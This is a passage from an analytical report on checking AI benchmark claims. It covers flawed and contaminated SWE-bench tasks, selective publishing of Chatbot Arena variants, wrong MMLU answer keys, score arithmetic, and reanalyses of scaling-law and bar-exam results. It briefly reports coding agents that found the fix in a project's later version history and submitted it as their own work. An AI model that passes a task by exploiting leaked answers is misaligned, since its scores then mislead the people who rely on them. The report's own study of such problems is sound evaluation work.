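The best-known dispute over what a pass means concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code from before the fix and a description of the problem, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem without breaking anything else. To create the set in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept the ones that seemed fair.

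*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) compared models' patches with the developers' own fixes by generating new tests on which the two behaved differently. Some patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests were incorrect. The study also found that SWE-bench skips test files that the original fix didn't modify, which significantly inflates scores.

METR applied a more demanding standard by asking whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches. According to Kirgis and colleagues, METR found that maintainers would reject nearly half of the patches that had passed. Many of the objections concerned readability, code quality or the project's conventions, so the share of patches that fail to fix the problem is probably well below half. But the maintainers' standard may be more relevant to someone who wants to know how much work a model saves.

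Other passes had help from leaked information. Kirgis and colleagues cite runs in which agents found later versions of the code, including the fix, in the project's version history. A patch obtained this way can look just like one the agent worked out itself, and only the transcript shows where it came from. These examples prove the leak existed, but correcting the scores would require counting the runs that used it.

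OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and contamination (models had seen the problems or solutions in training).

OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The review found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for, and another 5.1% had other faults.

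The 59.4% is the share of unfair tasks among those that o3 often failed, so it doesn't measure how many passes were wrong. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier.

Contamination may explain why models solved some of the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. These tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's gain over the previous six months. Lucky guesses might explain some of them. In one case, however, the model recalled a parameter from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description omitted it.

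OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. The post gives examples but not the share of tasks affected, so readers can't estimate how many points contamination added to the models' scores.

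Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew this advice in July after an audit found that about 30% of its public tasks were broken. By then, the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so at least about 10 of the 80.3 points must have come from broken tasks. The tests for those tasks may have been too lenient, or the model may have known the answers, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

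Ganhotra argues that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with the results of manual reviews, a list of hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. Ganhotra wants the same for developers' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit. With those verdicts, anyone could recalculate old scores without the faulty tasks, much as Kirgis and colleagues did for the airline test. However, a public list of hidden requirements could end up in training data and help later models pass. This risk matters less for a benchmark that developers have already abandoned.

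Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and reports results on 484 of its 500 tasks, so the page's scores aren't strictly comparable with those from the full set.

### Publishing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena has no answer key. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale, a model that is d points ahead of another wins with probability

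1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined records of about two million votes covering 243 models. They also collected 5,800 live comparisons between January and March 2025 to identify models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Developers could test many variants this way and publish the score of only one. The paper discloses that most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

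To see why this raises scores, suppose a developer submits k identical copies of a model and publishes the highest score. Each copy's measured score differs from the true one by random error. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.5/√3,000, or 0.9 percentage points, which is about 6.3 leaderboard points. The highest of k normally distributed values averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean for k = 2, 1.54 for k = 10, 2.00 for k = 27 and 2.25 for k = 50. Multiplying by 6.3 gives the middle column below. The last column assumes the variants also differ in true strength, with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented value).

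| Variants tested | Average gain, identical variants | Average gain, different variants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 12 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points |

None of the gain is real for the identical copies, compared with about nine-tenths of it in the last column. That part is real in the sense that Arena's users prefer the chosen variant, although their preference doesn't make it better at anything else.

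Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site with two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena, the leaderboard's operator, replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes the best of several scores is exploiting that noise. Arena's stronger objection is to the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. By the formula above, these gains would require standard deviations of 65 and 27 points, so they can't describe the same simulation. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the leaderboard, points out that the result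 depends entirely on the spread the researchers chose.

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. It adds that the gain shrinks as new votes come in. If a model has 3,000 votes from testing and gets 9,000 more after release, and all count equally, a 14-point gain from luck falls to 3.5. The advantage from choosing a stronger variant doesn't shrink, but Arena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

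The remaining disagreement is about fairness. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues show that a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger competitor that submits only one. They believe only some developers knew they could test many variants. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024 and any developer can submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It also promised that if a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

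Singh and colleagues could count Meta's variants from the records they had, but they could not measure how much Meta gained because the scores of the withdrawn variants are private. Arena has those scores. Publishing them would show how much the variants differed, which matters most in calculating the gain.

### Answer keys that twelve models dispute

Model outputs can also expose mistakes in a test's answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 chose the same answer and the key gave a different one, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already covered 34 of these. Yue and Vance found errors in 29 of the other 35 keys and left six unresolved.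 Including the earlier 34, 63 keys were wrong, and the models' shared answer was right for 61 of them.

Correcting these 61 keys would raise each model's score by 1.1 points and leave the ranking unchanged, because all 12 models gave the same answers. *From Small to Large* (2026) makes this point about medical tests, where close comparisons depend on questions that some models get right and others miss. Wrong keys among those questions could change a ranking, but searching for keys that every model disagrees with can't find them.

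The method also misses many errors. It flagged only 34 of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had found in the questions Yue and Vance used. Memorisation may be one reason, since a single model that has memorised a wrong key is enough to break the unanimity. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced MMLU-Redux, found that models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, possibly because they had seen the wrong answers in training.

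Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13–22% of the time, according to the answer keys of three tests.

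The evidence for the 29 new errors in MMLU therefore comes from the researchers' own checks, and they used the models' agreement only to choose which questions to check. *From Small to Large* used a model to do the checking as well. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed. This is weaker evidence, because Claude may share the other models' mistakes.

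## Checking and combining reported scores without the raw data

Developers often publish only a score, without per-item results or transcripts. Outsiders can still check whether the score is arithmetically possible, how much of it could be luck, and what the developer compared it with. With enough scores from different tests, they can also place hundreds of models on a common scale.

### Arithmetic on a single score

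Suppose a model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly. The standard error of a success rate p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 3.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If another model scores 83% on the same test, the 3-point difference is within the margin of about 5 points for comparing two such scores, assuming their errors are independent.

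That margin is usually too wide, because two models tend to miss the same hard questions. Comparing them question by question gives a narrower margin but requires per-item results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how evaluators can calculate and report this uncertainty themselves.

Another check is whether a reported score is possible given the number of questions. AIME, an American maths competition often used to test models, has 30 problems a year, so the score from a single run on one year's problems must be a multiple of 3.33 points. Thirteen correct answers give 43.3% and fourteen give 46.7%. A developer that reports 45% must have averaged several runs, left out some questions or made a mistake. For example, two runs with 27 correct answers out of 60 would average 45%. The check stops working when a developer averages many runs. With 64 runs, the possible scores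 are only 0.05 points apart, so any score printed to one decimal place is possible.

Scores on small tests have large sampling errors. A score of 50% on 30 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 18 percentage points in each direction.

### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, with a score in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of that percentile. OpenAI's technical report cites none, and the organisation that writes the Uniform Bar Exam doesn't publish percentiles.

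GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the simulated exam, with 158 out of 200 on multiple choice and 140 out of 200 on essays. The researchers who ran the exam mentioned a percentile chart in a footnote to an early draft. Martínez found that a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

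Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time test takers, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution. Official figures give a mean of 287.6, and Martínez worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass rate. The resulting table implies a standard deviation of about 35, which puts GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile.

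| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts the last group's overall figure at the 48th percentile, but the score distribution supports the 45th. About 31% of first-time candidates score below the usual pass mark of 270, and 62% score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beats 31 of every 69 who pass, or about 45%. In the paper's table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, so the abstract's figure may come from the wrong row.

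VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who had run the exam rejected Martínez's conclusion. The percentiles in the table could all be correct for their own groups, but OpenAI had described its estimates as conservative, and a chart full of repeat test-takers gives nearly the highest percentile available.

Martínez also replicated the multiple-choice score, using official questions and 50 new trials. GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The essay score is less certain. The original graders compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers whose own marks are unknown, and they didn't report using a formal rubric or having any training in bar exam grading. Fixing this would require grading the essays again, not just recalculating percentiles.

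### Gains measured from a low baseline

A claimed improvement is the difference between two scores, so it looks too large if the starting score is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in most of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. The papers reported large gains in mathematical reasoning, in some cases with random rewards or no external rewards. Chandak and colleagues compared the papers' starting scores with the developers' official scores or other researchers' standardised evaluations.

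One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained a small maths model from the Qwen family and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. It gave the untrained model's score as about 49%, while a standardised evaluation had found 64.3%. Using the higher baseline takes about 15 points off every gain:

| What the training rewarded | Claimed gain | Gain over a 64.3% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 points | about 14 |
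| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 points | about 11 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 points | about 9 |
| Random outputs | 21.4 points | about 6 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 points | about 1 |

The margin of error for the difference between two scores in this range is nearly 6 points, if the errors are independent. The gain from random rewards is therefore barely distinguishable from zero, and the gain from rewarding the format could easily be chance. In several of the other papers, the trained model scored lower than the correctly evaluated untrained model.

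Chandak and colleagues suspect that the training mostly taught the models to cope with the test's format. If so, a better prompt, a different temperature, a higher limit on answer length or a program that reads answers more reliably might produce the same gains without any training.

A commenter pointed out that this comparison takes the untrained model's score from one test setup and the trained model's score from another. If the better setup would also add 15 points to the trained model's score, the original gains would remain. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should test both versions in the same setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' teams hadn't released the trained weights. The commenter concluded that the original papers had given too little evidence for their claims, which is weaker than showing the claims to be false. I think the same conclusion applies to the table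 above.

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later studied why such surprising results appear in some experiments and not others. They traced the difference to how well the model already suited the task.

### A significance threshold for biological risk

In January 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helps people plan a biological threat. Biology experts and students worked through the stages of creating one, and half of the participants used GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concludes that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. On a ten-point scale, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

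Critics disputed the threshold for statistical significance. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. But someone who runs ten independent tests has a 40% chance of at least one such result even if no real effect exists. Many researchers therefore use a stricter threshold when they run several tests. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which gives 0.5% for ten.

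Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that OpenAI's results would have been statistically significant without the statistical correction OpenAI applied. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the correction needless and inappropriate. He added that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect, especially with only 25 people in each of the four groups.

A reader can estimate from the group sizes alone how large an effect the study could miss. With 25 people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(2/25), or 0.28 standard deviations of individual scores. The difference must exceed about 0.57 standard deviations to pass a 5% threshold, or about 0.83 to pass a 0.5% threshold. If GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, a study of this size would miss the effect more often than not, even at the uncorrected 5%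 threshold.

Both sides accept the same measured difference, and neither needed the raw data for this argument. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real effects, which is arguably the worse mistake in a study meant to give early warning of a danger.

### Chance variation in maths scores

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Apple researchers Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models they tested scored differently from version to version, and generally lower than on the original questions. Adding an irrelevant clause to a question reduced performance by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesised that language models of the time could not reason logically and instead replicated steps from their training data.

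*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, used the paper as a case study in statistical testing. Some variation in scores is unavoidable. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points. Among 50 such sets, the best and worst scores will typically be about 18 points apart, even if changing the names and numbers makes no difference to the model. The range is narrower if some templates are much harder than others, because the model then gets the same questions right and wrong each time.

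The score on the original questions also depends on only 100 answers, so for any one such model, a drop of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. A drop across nearly all models is stronger evidence, but the results aren't independent, because every model answered the same questions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) with a method that accounts for differences between questions. It found that the drops were often statistically weak and came partly from biases in the dataset, though it also identified specific kinds of failure.

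Sampling error can't explain the 65% drop when irrelevant clauses were added, so that result needs a different kind of check. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested the original paper's claims on frontier models from 2026, after finding no earlier work showing that newer models had overcome the problem.

### Putting many scores on one scale

Few models have scores on all the same benchmarks, so their averages aren't comparable. Pooling avoids this problem by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from all the published scores. It applies item response theory, which Moss used on METR's tasks, to whole benchmarks.

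Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − d))).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 points of ability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

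An example with invented scores shows how to compare models without a shared test. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. A model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty then scores 73% on it, and a model 10 points below scores 27%.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 73% | not tested |
| Model Q | 50% | 27% |
| Model R | not tested | 50% |

Q's scores imply that the hard benchmark is 10 points more difficult than the easy one. R's ability equals the hard benchmark's difficulty, and P's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so P and R are equally able.

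Expected scores depend only on differences between ability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes provide little information about ability. It also reports a 90% interval for each model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also used it to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

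Pooled scores can also predict results on other tests. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) summarised each of about 100 public models with a few ability scores instead of one. Model families differed in how efficiently they turned training compute into ability, but the relation between ability and benchmark performance was consistent across families. GPT-4's performance as an agent could be predicted from simpler, non-agentic tests. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve and could be predicted from smaller models. This partly answers Wei's objection that nobody had shown how to forecast the jumps, although it is easier to predict the performance of an existing model than of one nobody has built.

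### Falling costs and the open-weight lag

Researchers also combine published scores with prices and release dates. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks at different times. They followed each score on its own benchmark, so they didn't need a common ability scale. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on maths problems and 7- to 10-fold on game-based puzzles.

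The cost in their main example fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. The faster drop fits their finding that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

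Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used 4,605 benchmark scores to place 782 models on a single ability scale, then combined the results with list prices. At constant ability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. This is a much slower decline than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold drop, which is a fall of 92% a year. The two results are compatible because Roodman and Bye track the cheapest way to answer a question, while Zhu measures the price of a token across the whole range of models on sale. Zhu also looked at the cost of completed tasks but had too little data to establish a decline or to test Epoch AI's figure.

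The lag of open-weight models is easier to calculate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the score of the best open-weight model on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

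The lag depends on when it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights became public on 4 November. Extrapolating from past lags is riskier still. In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, showed that a straight line through the lags on Artificial Analysis's main index reached zero on 3 December, the day for which Raschka later measured a lag of 93 days. Dborin didn't trust the line, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

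The measured lag depends on the choice of benchmark. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on the ECI since January 2026, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for cybersecurity alone. A single ability score doesn't show such differences between fields.

### Errors that survive pooling

Pooling averages out random, independent errors, but evaluators use different prompts and tools, and these differences can consistently favour the same models. In Martínez's bar exam tests, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a minimal prompt and 79.5% with a detailed one that included worked examples. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that difference corresponds to nearly 5 points of ability, more than half the average ECI gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models. If one developer always uses better prompts than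 the others, its models will look more capable on every benchmark, and adding benchmarks won't correct this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons as future work.

An error in one score can also change the estimates for other models. In the example with P, Q and R, suppose that Q scored 27% on the hard benchmark because a tool crashed, and would otherwise have scored 50%. Using the corrected score, the two benchmarks are equally difficult, and R is 10 points less able than P instead of equal to it. One such error does little harm when many models link the benchmarks, but sometimes few do. Anthropic built an internal version of the index, mostly from its own private benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the subject, explains that this version's scores aren't comparable with the public ones because too few results connect the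 two sets.

Contamination of test questions is harder to detect, because it may leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Zhu's scale depends on ten older benchmarks that link early models to recent ones, and six of them showed signs consistent with contamination. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking (the correlation between the old and new orders was 0.998). But it changed the distances between models, and the estimated price decline became much slower under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. A pooled scale can therefore rank models reliably without reliably measuring the gaps between them. Contamination is also hard to separate from differences in testing, because developers had reported 40% of the scores on the ten linking benchmarks, compared with 19% on the rest.

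Contamination may affect the open-weight lag too. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions are not available for training. The difference could arise if open-weight models trained more on public test questions than closed models did, but the private benchmarks may also test different skills.

Finally, scores are often missing for a reason. Epoch AI says it prioritizes testing frontier models, so it has fewer results for smaller ones. Developers choose which benchmarks to report and sometimes, as on Chatbot Arena, which of many model variants to publish. Suppose a developer runs eight equally difficult benchmarks, each with a random error of 5 points, and reports only the four best scores. Their average will be about 3.6 points too high. The formula treats the missing scores as if they followed the same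 curve as the published ones, so the interval around the model's ability doesn't widen to reflect the selection. Raschka's lags have a similar problem, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they never released.

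## What outsiders cannot check and what happens when they find an error

Outsiders can find an error only if it shows up in what the developer released. If the Chinchilla team had measured every loss 0.05 too low, for example, a refit would match the data just as closely and give a value of E that is also 0.05 too low, so outsiders could not detect the mistake from the 245 recovered points. They also can't see runs that a developer never reported, or tell whether an undisclosed training set contained the test questions.

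### What developers disclose

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models tracks how much AI companies reveal about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many products. Its Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays for data labour. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 six months later, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an average of 40.

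These averages aren't strictly comparable. Stanford CRFM found that reports for the second edition contained previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of the 21-point rise may have come from asking developers for information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers updated the indicators for the 2025 edition, made several of them harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time. Part of the fall therefore reflects a harder test. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also describes large drops at individual companies, including Meta, which went from 60 to 31.

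The weakest areas have changed less. In 2024, developers scored 46% for transparency about the resources that go into building a model, compared with 61% for the model itself and 65% for how people use it. In 2025, they were most opaque about training data and training compute, which many reanalysts need. Outsiders can't place a model on a scaling law without knowing how many parameters it has and how many tokens it was trained on. If they can't search the training data for test questions, they have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

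A company can score high on the index even if nobody can check its results. It can earn points for describing its policies and still withhold the per-item results of its evaluations.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers who use language models identify what could make their inferences wrong, describe how they reduced those risks and justify their choice of model. A reanalyst could similarly list the undisclosed facts that might overturn the result. For the Chinchilla refit, the main one is whether the recovered runs represent all the runs.

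### Choices made after seeing the data

A reanalyst usually knows the published answer and has looked at the data before deciding which points to keep. Teams that refitted scaling laws handled unusual points differently. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five unusual runs. Lovelace and colleagues kept all of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs up to 64 epochs in their main comparison of scaling laws. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* describes this choice as more lenient than the original team's filter. Czech and colleagues mostly removed outliers before fitting and minimised squared errors, while the Chinchilla team used the Huber loss to limit the influence of outliers.

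All these choices are defensible, but having so many makes it easy to find a disagreement. Three decisions with two options each allow eight analyses. Suppose the eight estimates of the exponent a vary randomly around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest will be about 0.028 too high on average. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that would make the recommended model 21% too large, even though none of the eight analyses contains a mistake. Someone who reports only the most surprising estimate could therefore appear to have found an error in a sound result.

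Reporting all the reasonable analyses removes this problem, or at least shows readers how much the answer depends on the choices. ErnestScribbler and Barry did this for METR's time horizons. Sharing code also helps, because others can find the step that produced a disagreement, as the Shape of Code blogger did with the Chinchilla model sizes.

Contacting the original team before publication is a cheap way to catch misunderstandings. Moss conceded having misdescribed METR's 80% horizon only after METR researchers had replied to the published post. Experiments by critics can also be faulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a team that challenged a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. (Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author, also led the paper that called emergent abilities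 a mirage.)

Medical researchers have tried a stricter safeguard. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, kept the person doing each reanalysis from knowing the published result:

1. A journal reviewed the research plan and agreed to publish the study whatever it found.
2. One researcher collected each trial's data and protocol.
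3. A second researcher, who had not seen the published report or the original code, wrote an analysis plan, registered it publicly and analysed the data.
4. Two researchers who had not done the analysis compared its result with the published one.
5. If the conclusions differed, the second researcher got the original analysis plan and looked for the cause. A senior statistician would then handle any disagreement that remained.

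The agreement with the journal matters as much as the blinding, because it removes the incentive to find an error. In AI, it would be hard to find a qualified analyst who hasn't heard of the 20-to-1 rule. But an outsider could register the filters and the fitting procedure before extracting the points from a figure.

### Corrections that stay separate from the original

The Chinchilla team confirmed its fitting error in 2024, but researchers still use the old exponents. In 2026, Czech and colleagues tested the parabola method on noise-free data simulated from what they call "the published Chinchilla loss surface", with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They knew about the refit, because they used its method to extract data from the Llama 3 chart.

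Czech and colleagues could have made their point with any unequal exponents, but the size of the error depends on α − β, which is 0.06 for the printed exponents and −0.018 for the refitted ones. With the refitted exponents, the recommended number of tokens in their widest simulation would have been about 1.5% too high instead of 5.1% too low. They note that β is typically larger than α for text, which is true of the refitted exponents but not the printed ones.

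Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar case involving a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper on learning to summarise from human feedback. The formula concerns best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a second model picks the one it scores highest. OpenAI's researchers calculated how far this moves the distribution of answers from the original model's, measured by the KL divergence, as

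ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Other researchers later showed that the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a model gives the same answer every time, picking the best of 16 changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero, but the formula gives 1.84. Several studies had relied on the formula, including work on what happens when developers optimise too hard for a reward. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues knew, nobody had checked whether using the correct divergence changes those results.

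Such errors persist partly because the largest machine learning conferences have no editors who can attach a correction to an accepted paper or retract it, so the original authors decide whether to do anything. The 2014 paper that introduced Doc2Vec, a method that represents documents as lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

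### Where a critique can appear

Critics can submit to a conference's main track, as happened with an award-winning 2021 paper that re-evaluated more than 16 prominent publications on deep reinforcement learning. Some of the work the paper examined was six years old by then, and researchers had spent much of that time building on improvements that weren't real. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that papers criticizing earlier work have a harder time in peer review, because reviewers often don't care about the work being criticized and occasionally have ties to it.

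The other options give critics less visibility. ICLR, one of the main conferences, allows public comments on submissions. Schaeffer used one to argue that a 2025 submission had intentionally suppressed contradictory evidence. The area chair rejected the paper but was overruled, and the conference honored it with a Spotlight. The online journal Distill published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), but the critique has only 2% as many citations as the original. Another researcher noticed that the team behind a new training algorithm had compared it with a badly tuned baseline. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, believing the field wouldn't value a paper about it.

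Many reanalyses of frontier AI results appeared as preprints, blog posts or forum posts. These can work well when the original team responds, as METR's staff did to Moss and as Borgeaud did on Twitter. But no independent expert has to review them, and the attention they get depends on how many people follow the author. A team can also ignore a blog post more easily than a peer-reviewed paper.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous and constructive, whether it addresses the original paper's central claims, and how much it changes the field's understanding. The original team could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while its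 interpretation is misleading, which is the issue in the dispute over emergent abilities.

NeurIPS, another of the main conferences, published the proposal in its track for position papers and has since adopted something close to it. Its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running venue for such studies, an official track of the December 2026 conference in Sydney. The track accepts studies that confirm a result as well as those that fail to reproduce it, which should reduce the pressure to find an error. Papers must first pass peer review at the journal TMLR, and they are published there rather than in the conference proceedings.

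The track covers less than Schaeffer and colleagues wanted. Submissions must focus on reproducibility, replicability or generalisability, and the original work must have appeared in a top machine learning conference or journal since 2025. A new refit of the Chinchilla data would not qualify because the original study came out in 2022. A critique of a technical report that a company published only on its own website would not qualify either, although developers make many of their claims about frontier models this way.

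### What medicine found when it counted

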